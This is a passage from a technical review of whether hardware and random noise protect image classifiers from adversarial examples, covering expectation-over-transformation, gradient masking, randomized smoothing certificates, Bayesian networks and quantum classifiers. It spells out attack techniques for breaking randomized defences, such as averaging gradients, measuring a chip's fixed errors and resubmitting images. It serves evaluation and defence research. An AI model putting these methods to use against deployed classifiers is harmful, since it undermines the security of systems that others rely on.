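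A defence can look stronger than it is when an attack relies on a poor approximation of it. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations, such as blurring and cropping, to each image. BaRT's designers had attacked it using small neural networks trained to approximate the transformations. On a version of BaRT that has exact gradients, this kind of attack left 65 percent accuracy, compared with 41 percent for an attack that treated the transformations as if they did nothing and 26 percent for one that used the exact gradients. Attacks on analog chips assume exact multiplication in the backward pass, which is probably a much closer match to the chip than those networks were to BaRT's transformations, but any mismatch still makes the chip look safer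 than it is.

For vanishing and exploding gradients, the attacker can often rewrite the problem in terms of different variables so that the long chain drops out.

### Averaging over many runs

The standard answer to stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). Let f_r be the network when its random numbers take the value r. The attacker wants to raise the average loss over all values of r, and the gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients:

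$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\,L(f_r(x), y) = \mathbb{E}_r\,\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y) .$$

In practice, the attacker computes the gradient for n separate runs, averages them, takes one PGD step and repeats.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is 1, and each run adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging n runs divides that standard deviation by √n, so 16 runs reduce it to 1 and 64 runs to 0.5.

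| Runs averaged | Noise in the average | Chance of the right sign | Share of the full increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 16 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 98% | 95% |

The last column assumes that all pixels matter equally, so that each wrong sign cancels a right one. Even a single run gives the attacker some information. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise to 8 would raise the number from 64 to 256.

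PGD with many steps already does some of this averaging. If each run gives the right sign 60 percent of the time and the true gradient stays about the same, then about 60 out of 100 small steps move the pixel the right way and 40 move it the wrong way. The net movement is about 20 steps, typically varying by about 10 through chance, so the pixel ends up on the right side of its starting value about 98 percent of the time. An average of 64 runs gives the right sign equally often. The steps have to be small because if one step could carry the pixel across its whole permitted range, its final position would depend only on the last run.

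### What averaging does to fixed errors

Averaging removes only the noise that changes between runs, so a chip's fixed errors remain. Suppose these errors change the gradient at a pixel from 1 on the digital copy to −0.5 on the chip. An attacker who averages runs of the digital copy will still get 1, which has the wrong sign, no matter how many runs they use. Averaging runs on the chip gives −0.5, the gradient needed to attack it. Once the attacker has measured the fixed errors, the measurements stay accurate until the chip drifts.

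An attacker who knows the type of chip but has no access to the target can also draw the fixed errors at random and average over many simulated chips. The resulting image should work on a typical chip, although it won't be the best one for any particular chip.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a software defence based on the same distinction. It adds a deliberate, repeatable bias to the scores an attacker sees, because averaging reduces variance but does not remove bias. The defence withstood EOT and an attack that looks for patterns in a defence's behaviour, though the paper notes that this comparison does not prove the bias was the reason.

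Noise that changes slowly falls between fixed noise and noise that is fresh in every run. Suppose the noise of 4 in the example has a slow part of 2.4 and a fast part of 3.2 (the squares add up to 16). If the attacker averages 64 runs made in quick succession, the fast part shrinks to 0.4, but the slow part is the same in every run and stays at 2.4. For an image submitted much later, when the slow part has changed, the average has the right sign only about 66 percent of the time. For an image submitted straight away, the slow part is still present, and the attacker has effectively measured it. An evaluation on real hardware should therefore report how much time passed between preparing the images and testing them.

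### The record of randomized software defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers argued they could withstand white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly zeroes some of the signals in each layer. Its designers had tested it with only one gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 percent at a budget of about 4/255 and to zero at 8/255. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8 percent accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to zero. That test counted an attack as successful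 only if the network got the image wrong in all ten runs, so lucky draws cannot explain the result.

Adversarial training, which does not depend on randomness at run time, kept 47 percent accuracy at 8/255.

Designers then began to test against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, although the designers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

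In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether earlier attacks had needed averaging. They repeated five of those attacks without it, changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | With averaging: gradients used, success | Without averaging: gradients used, success |
|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 30,000, 100% | 1,000, 99.0% |
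| Random resizing and padding | 30,000, 100% | 200, 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000, 100% | 500, 100% |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest signals in each layer) | 100,000, 100% | 40,000, 98.4% |
| The Odds are Odd (detects attacks by adding noise) | 4,000, 100% | 4,000, 96.1% |

Ordinary PGD was almost as successful as EOT in every case, because it averages out the noise across its steps. EOT helped only when the noise was strong. Against large random noise on every pixel, EOT with 100 steps and ten gradients per step succeeded 40.3 percent of the time. Ordinary PGD with 1,000 steps and one gradient per step, which uses the same total computation, succeeded 34.8 percent of the time.

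If the IBM chip's fresh noise is modest, a long PGD attack may already have averaged out much of it, and explicit averaging would add little. Only a test with more runs per step could show whether this is the case.

Averaging out the noise is sometimes far too weak to break a defence on its own. Sitawarin and colleagues built their own random-transformation defence, tuned it for robustness, and attacked it in three ways. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and AutoAttack is a widely used package of attacks that includes Square.

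| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Improved attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

The improved attack averages the network's raw scores before it computes the loss, uses a simpler loss function, and carries some of each step over into the next to smooth out the noise. It still needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. On CIFAR-10 it gained only four points over PGD with EOT, so the defence kept some robustness. But a network with ordinary adversarial training was more robust on both datasets, with an accuracy of 45.30 percent on CIFAR-10 and 37.10 percent on Imagenette.

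AutoAttack did worst because most of its attacks stop the first time the network misclassifies the image. In a noisy network, that error may be a fluke, and the network may classify the same image correctly on the next run.

Randomness can also defeat the usual check for gradient masking, which is to try an attack that uses no gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, trained networks with strongly masked gradients. The gradient-free Square attack was partly effective against a single network but failed against a group of three from which the system picked one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, one such group kept 90.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2 percent under an attack designed for that group. The version of AutoAttack for randomized networks would not have exposed the problem, because it contains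 only gradient attacks.

Noise can hamper the PGD, Square and OnePixel attacks, so their agreement on IBM's chip is weaker evidence against masking than it would be on deterministic hardware.

### Recovering accuracy gives up protection

Strong noise lowers clean accuracy, so designers usually train the network to tolerate it. Gao and colleagues showed that this training undoes the defence. They prove it for a simple classification problem in which each input is a single number. The inputs of one class are centred on +1 and those of the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier chooses a class by the sign. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 to every input. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

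| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote over many runs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The noise helps by the measure that Gao and colleagues use (third column). Retraining moves the threshold to allow for the noise's mean of 1, which recovers some accuracy but loses some of the gain. A majority vote recovers all the accuracy and loses the entire gain. The gain was never of much use, because the noisy classifier gives fewer correct answers under attack than the one without noise (last column).

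Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real image classifiers. When they trained a network to tolerate up to six of BaRT's transformations, its clean accuracy rose above 90 percent and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100 percent.

The theorem covers noise added to the input of a simple classifier, not noise on the weights of a large network, so it does not prove that noisy training removes an analog chip's protection. But a designer can't assume that a chip will stay resistant to attack as training makes its answers steadier.

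### What remains after averaging

More recent evaluations also found large differences between defences under adaptive attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that BaRT and a defence based on JPEG compression fell below 10 percent accuracy on two networks at a budget of 4/255, while the defence it proposes stayed above 50 percent. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against substitute gradients and black-box attacks, which is a clear case of masking. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, resisted all of these attacks.

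Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative network to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard versions fell to 0.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that averages over 20 runs. That attack makes smooth changes across the image without keeping the change to each pixel within a small limit, so the result isn't comparable with the PGD figures.

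In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that diffusion purification kept 71.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ordinary PGD, and 59.3 percent when the attack averaged over the noise with EOT. When they fixed the random numbers, so that the attacker prepared the image against the same draw that would later process it, accuracy fell to 23.7 percent.

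Averaging could not close that gap because it finds an image that works against the average network, while the defence uses a single new draw of noise for each image. Yuezhang and Wei therefore regard EOT as a transfer attack. They found that its changes to an image had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best changes for a particular draw. They describe the extra robustness as gradient masking, which is reasonable for a software defence because an attacker might learn or control the random-number generator's seed. On a chip, nobody can know the next draw of thermal noise, so the extra protection is real against an attacker who gets only one try.

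It is probably also much smaller on a chip. In their diffusion models, changing the random numbers caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as changing the attacked image did, so networks with different draws behave almost as if they were unrelated. The noise in a useful analog chip has to be weak enough to leave most answers unchanged, so the gradients from two runs should be much more alike.

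An attacker with several tries can also turn fresh noise to advantage. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who submits the same image again and again and needs only one wrong answer. If the network classifies the image correctly with probability p on each independent run, it is right N times in a row with probability

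$$p^N .$$

At p = 0.9, the network survives ten tries 35 percent of the time and fifty tries about 0.5 percent of the time. A deterministic network gives the same answer every time, so submitting the same image again doesn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random numbers in three defences to test whether the randomness contributed to their robustness. For two of them, robustness hardly changed. The third, diffusion purification, kept 67 percent accuracy with one fixed draw and 83 percent when it alternated between two, compared with 88 percent in its original form. They conclude that most of its robustness comes from the clean-up process. Yuezhang and Wei found a much lower figure of 23.7 percent, which suggests that the earlier attack was too weak to support this conclusion, although the two studies used different set-ups.

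### The argument from Bayesian networks

Bayesian neural networks also draw new weights for every run, and some researchers have argued that this makes them inherently robust. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) proves that under ideal conditions the average gradient is zero, so EOT would have no direction to follow.

The proof assumes unlimited training data, a network large enough to fit any function, and a starting distribution that favours no particular weights. Realistic images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data, every plausible network fits that surface perfectly, so the loss doesn't change along it and any remaining gradient must point off it. The data don't determine what a network does off the surface, so for every plausible network whose loss rises in one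 direction there, an equally plausible one has a loss that falls by the same amount, and the two gradients cancel.

An image with a zero gradient can still be vulnerable, because the gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose two plausible networks both give a picture a "cat" probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a raw score of 2.2. An attack raises the score by 3 in one network and lowers it by 3 in the other. The effects of a tiny step in this direction cancel, but after the full step the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.31, and their average falls to 0.65. An attacker could find this direction by starting from a slightly altered image, where the gradient is no longer zero.

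Carbone and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They obtained weights either by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the correct distribution closely, or by variational inference, an approximation that takes less computation. On MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, accuracy was 97.0 percent under the gradient attack PGD and 96.0 percent under another, FGSM. Changing every pixel by the same amount in a random direction lowered accuracy to 85.0 percent. Random changes also did more damage than either gradient attack in two of the other three tests.

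Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, as the theory predicts. It is also one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list, since a working gradient attack should easily beat random changes. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that real networks never reach the ideal limit, that nobody can measure how close a network is to it, and that their own tests did not include gradient-free attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the work and reports that Bayesian networks also resisted gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks did.

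In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found three errors in the code behind these results. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The code twice applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. It also averaged the gradients of the separate losses, even though a Bayesian network's answer depends on the average of its predictions.

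The last error weakens the attack by giving the most weight to draws on which it has already succeeded. If p_i is the probability that draw i gives to the correct label, the usual loss for that draw is −log p_i, and its gradient is the gradient of p_i divided by −p_i. A draw with p_i = 0.01 therefore gets 90 times the weight of one with p_i = 0.9. Averaging the probabilities before taking the loss gives both draws equal weight.

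After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from the originally reported 97.0 percent to 2.19 percent for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and from 93.8 percent to 0.07 percent for variational inference. The errors may not account for the whole drop, because Carbone and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Feng and colleagues normally allow 0.3 on MNIST.

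Feng and colleagues also trained Bayesian networks with four different methods and found no significant advantage over ordinary networks, even at smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a PGD attack that averaged only ten draws per step, the Bayesian networks kept 4.2 to 5.3 percent accuracy and the ordinary one kept 4.7 percent. The researchers dispute the theorem's relevance to networks that people can train in practice, not the theorem itself.

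A Bayesian network's uncertainty about an image might still help detect an attack. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They discarded the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. A perfect detector would score 87.5 percent, a random one 50 percent, and one that always discarded the clean images first 12.5 percent. Their attack first makes the network wrong and then makes it confident. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the score to about 20 percent, so the networks were more certain of the attacked images than of the clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST scored highest, at 60 percent, only slightly better than chance.

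Drawing the weights from physical devices would not change any of this, because the attack averages over draws in the same way whether they come from a device or a digital generator.

### The defenders' reply

Averaging takes extra queries, and attackers cannot always make many. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests this with a Square attack that repeats each query up to ten times and averages the scores. The attack succeeded almost 80 percent of the time against one older noise defence and 70 percent against two others. But 1,000 attack steps then took 10,000 queries, which the owner of an online service might notice or block. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that random defences hinder attackers who can make only a few queries.

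Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes more computing time, say ten seconds instead of one. This is convincing when the attacker can run everything on a private computer, as with a published software defence, but less convincing for a sealed chip, where every measurement needs access to the device. An attack fitted to one chip may also fail on another.

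An attacker without access to the chip can average over simulated chips instead, but the IBM team found that attacks succeed less often when the images are prepared on a simulation.

These are good reasons to expect hardware noise to slow some attackers, but they apply only to attackers with limited access. A designer who relies on them should therefore say how many queries the attacker can make and whether the attacker can obtain the same chip.

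### Tests for a hardware-noise defence

Before anyone credits hardware noise with protecting a network, the evaluation should include these tests:

1. **Digital controls.** Attack the same trained network on exact digital hardware, then on digital hardware with simulated random noise of the same size.
2. **Measured fixed errors.** Let the attacker measure the target chip and build its errors into the attack. Report the results with and without this knowledge.
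3. **Enough averaging.** Increase the number of runs per step, and separately the number of steps, until the success rate stops rising. Average the scores in gradient-free attacks too.
4. **Frozen noise.** In a simulation, use the same noise draw to prepare and to evaluate each image. This shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the draw.
5. **Signs of masking.** Check that the gradients are not zero, that many steps beat one step, that white-box attacks beat transferred ones, and that gradient attacks beat random changes. Raise the budget until accuracy is no better than guessing.
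6. **Repeated submission.** Submit each finished image many times and report the success rate after one try and after many. Do the same with clean images, because noise alone will cause some errors.
7. **Both measures of success.** Report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack alongside the attack success rate.

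## When noise gives a provable guarantee

Randomized smoothing gives a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a classifier's answer, whereas testing can only show that the attacks tried have failed. The proof requires random noise of a known kind and amount, which normally comes from a digital generator. Device noise could replace it only if it met the proof's conditions, and most device noise does not.

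### The smoothing theorem

Take any classifier f, add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every input value, and record the answer. Repeat this many times with new noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the most common answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change to the input shorter than R can alter g's answer, where

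$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right) .$$

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normal random number has a 90 percent chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With s = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32.

This radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas most of the attacks above limited the change to each pixel separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows one value to change by about 82 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 1.5 levels each. The guarantee therefore covers every attack that changes each value by at most 1/255, but not every attack with a limit of 2/255.

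The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on the original x and the other on the attacked image x + δ. If δ is short compared with s, the clouds overlap heavily, so f cannot give very different answers on them. Suppose there are two classes and f is right on 90 percent of the first cloud. The attacker does best if all of f's errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, on the side towards which the attack moves the image. Even then, the share of correct votes after the attack is

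$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{s}\right) .$$

This is 68 percent for a change of length 0.2 and falls to 50 percent at 0.32. A real network's errors are usually placed less favorably for an attacker, so it may withstand larger attacks, but Cohen and colleagues showed that knowing only p_A and p_B is not enough to prove a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the owner runs n noisy copies and uses a statistical lower limit on p_A. That limit is below 1 even when every copy gets the same label. At 99.9 percent confidence, 100 matching labels give a lower limit of 0.933 and a radius of 1.5s. With 100,000 matching labels, the radius rises only to 3.8s.

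### Why an informed attacker gains nothing

The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the voting rule, and averages as many gradients as they like. The proof covers every change to the image within the radius, however the attacker finds it, so the defence does not depend on hiding gradients.

The attacker must not be able to predict the noise draws, however. The theorem applies to a vote over infinitely many noisy runs, but the system estimates the result from a finite number. Someone who knew the draws in advance could search for an image that fools those runs, so a digital generator needs a secret starting value. The attacker can also push the vote close to a tie, in which case Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure usually declines to answer.

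Smoothing can help a deep network even though a majority vote removed all the benefit of noise in the example from Gao and colleagues. Their classifier had a single flat boundary, so smoothing did not change its answers. A deep network has a much more irregular boundary, which voting can even out. Cohen and colleagues also trained their networks on noisy images, because f must classify those images well for the vote to be decisive.

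### What smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues certified networks on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed network both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. The radii are modest. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, shifts each value by about a third of a brightness level. Certifying one image took 100,000 runs and 110 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting without a certificate took 100 runs and 0.15 seconds, but the system returned no answer for 12 percent of images.

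Current systems often remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does. Sampling still takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticizes smoothing for needing thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and for having a small chance of issuing a false certificate. It instead uses networks with a mathematical limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, which gives a certificate without random sampling.

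Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of samples or extend smoothing to new tasks. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive scaling rules that allow 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss. To apply smoothing to models that answer questions about images, they have a second model sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* covers simultaneous changes to an image and its text. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use tighter confidence intervals to narrow the gap between proven and observed robustness.

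Small devices can run smoothing too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certificates for CIFAR-10 computed on a Raspberry Pi 4.

### What device noise would have to satisfy

The theorem allows f itself to be random. The owner of a noisy analog chip could therefore add digital noise to the input, run the chip many times and certify the result without knowing how the chip's noise is distributed. The runs would still have to be independent and the chip would have to stay stable. In this arrangement the radius comes from the digital noise, so the device noise contributes nothing to it. To replace the digital noise, device noise would have to meet stricter conditions:

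- Its distribution must be known. The radius is proportional to s, so overestimating s by 20 percent overstates the radius by 20 percent. The shape matters too. Telegraph noise jumps between a few distinct levels, and an attack that shifts the signal off those levels produces values that never occurred around the original image. The original vote then gives no information about the attacked image.
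- It must not depend on the input. Otherwise the attacker changes the noise as well as the signal.
- It must be fresh for every vote. A chip with only fixed errors would give the same answer 100,000 times. Anyone who mistook these for independent votes would certify a radius of 3.8s for a network with no proven robustness at all.
- It must stay the same between certification and use. Drift changes the network, and slow fluctuations make votes taken in quick succession partly repeat one another.

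Even digital noise does not fully meet the first condition, because a computer stores each number with a finite number of digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) uses this limitation to build a simple classifier that receives false certificates, then proposes a corrected procedure.

A search of arXiv turned up no certificate computed from noise measured on an analog chip. Lammie and colleagues characterized the noise of IBM's chip in detail, but they tested its robustness only with attacks.

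### Certifying noise on the outputs

Noise inside a network can also help prove that the network is robust to adversarial examples. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which adds a layer of random noise to the network. PixelDP uses the mathematics of differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database so that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. It treats the pixels of an image as the records.

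The noise usually goes in early, for example after the first layer. Lecuyer and colleagues scale it to that layer's sensitivity, which is the largest change in the layer's output that an input change of length 1 can cause. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, this is the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖. The guarantee holds whatever later layers do with the noisy signal, as long as no connection carries the noise-free signal around the noise layer.

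PixelDP certified 60 percent accuracy for changes of length up to 0.1 on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but lowered clean accuracy by about 9 points. Its formula is looser than the later theorem. For s = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, it gives a radius of about 0.10 instead of 0.32.

Combining PixelDP's layout with Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a certificate for analog output noise. The certificate for general noise is not in either paper, but deriving it takes only three steps. Suppose the first layer computes z = Wx + n, where n is normal noise with covariance matrix C. This matrix gives the variance of the noise on each output and how the noise on different outputs varies together.

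1. Multiply z by C^(−1/2), assuming that C is invertible. The result is C^(−1/2)Wx plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.
2. Treat the rest of the network as a function of this rescaled signal. Nothing is lost, because multiplying by C^(1/2) recovers z.
3. An attack d moves the centre of the rescaled signal by C^(−1/2)Wd. Applying the theorem with s = 1, the vote cannot change if

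$$\lVert C^{-1/2} W d\rVert < \frac{1}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right) .$$

For example, suppose two outputs have independent noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. An attack that shifts both by 0.1 moves them by 1 and 0.25 standard deviations, a combined length of 1.03. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 the limit is 1.28, so the attack cannot change the vote. Doubling the attack gives 2.06, which the certificate does not cover. The same shift adds more to the length when an output has less noise, so a single very quiet output can push the length past the limit.

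Noise and rounding in later layers do not invalidate this result, provided that they depend on the input only through z. However, the first layer's own noise may be too weak to give a useful guarantee. In the model of Rasch and colleagues, output noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. If inputs run from 0 to 1 and ‖W‖ is 2, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify only perturbations up to a length of 0.04 × 3.8 / 2 = 0.076. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about a third of a brightness level per value, compared with more than four levels for digital input noise with s = 0.25.

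Training can shrink the radius further by enlarging W, which makes the noise relatively weaker. Borras and colleagues observed W growing in networks trained with fixed-size noise. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this growth by holding the first layer's sensitivity constant during training.

### Why weight noise does not fit

Independent weight errors of standard deviation s add noise of standard deviation s‖x‖ to each output, so an attack that changes the length of x changes the spread of the noisy outputs as well as their centre. The theorem covers only changes in the centre. Even a small change in spread can matter, because with 10,000 independent outputs, later layers could in principle estimate the noise variance to within about 1.4 percent and respond to it. A certificate must hold for every network consistent with the votes, including one that does this.

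Scaling every image to the same length would keep the spread constant if all weights had equally strong noise. In real memory devices, read noise depends on the conductance, so the spread would still depend on which pixels are bright. Output noise also did better than weight noise in the IBM team's attack tests, although those tests are not evidence about certificates.

Weight noise is better suited to certifying a network against changes to its weights. *Cert-LAS* (2026) describes how this protects watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let owners prove a model is theirs. The guarantee is that no sufficiently small change to the weights can remove the watermark. It does not carry over directly to changes to an input image, because changing the input also changes the effect of the weight noise.

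### Quantum classifiers

A quantum classifier encodes an input in the state of a set of quantum bits, applies a circuit, and measures the result. Even without noise, each measurement gives a class at random, so the system repeats the process and picks the most common class.

Real quantum hardware also suffers from depolarizing noise, which in its simplest form replaces the state with a completely random one with probability p. A hundred steps with a 1 percent chance each give a total p of 63 percent. If a class has probability y without noise and there are K classes, its probability becomes

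$$\tilde y = \frac{p}{K} + (1-p)\,y .$$

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, used differential privacy to derive a certificate that improves as p increases. They measured the size of an attack by trace distance, which runs from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that a measurement can always tell apart.

The title overstates the result. Du and colleagues also prove that this noise never changes which class is most likely, because it pulls all the probabilities towards 1/K by the same factor. Given enough measurements, the noisy classifier therefore gives the same answer as the noise-free one for any input, attacked or not. The noise doesn't remove any adversarial inputs, but it makes more of the classifier's existing robustness provable by this method.

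*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives certificates that need no added noise. The simplest has a radius of (p_A − p_B)/2. The table applies both methods to a two-class classifier whose winning class has a probability of 0.9 without noise.

| Noise p | Probability of winning class | Radius, Du and colleagues | Radius, Weber and colleagues | Measurements needed |
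|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 4× |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 100× |

This comparison follows from putting the noisy probabilities into Weber and colleagues' formulas, though they do not make it themselves. The first radius approaches but never exceeds 0.40. Their tightest bound for a single quantum bit starts at 0.45, stays there at p = 0.1 and 0.5, and falls to 0.41 at p = 0.9. They say noise enhances that bound, but this is true only if the winning class keeps the same probability as the noise grows.

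More noise requires more measurements, as the last column shows. The gap between the classes shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, so the number of measurements needed to see it grows as 1/(1 − p)². When Du and colleagues attacked one example in a simulation with p = 0.5, 50 measurements gave the wrong label, while 500 and 5,000 gave the right one.

*QUPID* (2026) combines depolarizing noise with ordinary random noise to certify an anomaly detector for power grids. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) instead computes a robustness radius from the class probabilities alone. The model's owner can estimate these probabilities by running the circuit repeatedly on real hardware.

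Experiments give little support for noise as a defence. Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, simulated quantum classifiers on several small datasets. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, noise of p = 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 56 to 58 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 82.5 to 79 percent. At p = 0.5, both accuracies were 49 percent, about the level of guessing. The simple formula assumes that noise acts uniformly on the whole state and predicts no loss of clean accuracy, so the simulated noise probably did not act that way.

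The certificates also shrank. When Winderl and colleagues applied the formula of Du and colleagues to a classifier for two handwritten digits, the average certified distance fell from 0.024 at p = 0.1 to 0.0015 at p = 0.5. With all ten digits, the average at p = 0.5 was negative. The formula gives a negative value when it can't certify any distance.

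## Bayesian neural networks that draw their weights from devices

Several groups have built or simulated hardware that uses device noise to generate the random weights of a Bayesian neural network. This is more demanding than randomized smoothing, which needs only one known noise level for the whole input.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a medical device classifies heartbeats. One recording may be so noisy that it fits two diagnoses equally well. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not reduce it. Another recording may show a condition that was missing from the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more examples would reduce. It is useful to know which kind is present, because a doctor might repeat an ambiguous measurement but refer an unfamiliar condition to a specialist.

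The usual way to separate them relies on entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

which is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. If draw t of the weights gives the class probabilities p_t, and p̄ is their average over T draws, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)}_{\text{from the data}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{from the model}} .$$

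The data term is the average uncertainty within each draw. The model term I is the rest of the total uncertainty, and it measures how much the draws disagree.

| Two draws | Total | From the data | From the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both pairs have the same average and differ only in the split. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer every time, so its model term is always zero.

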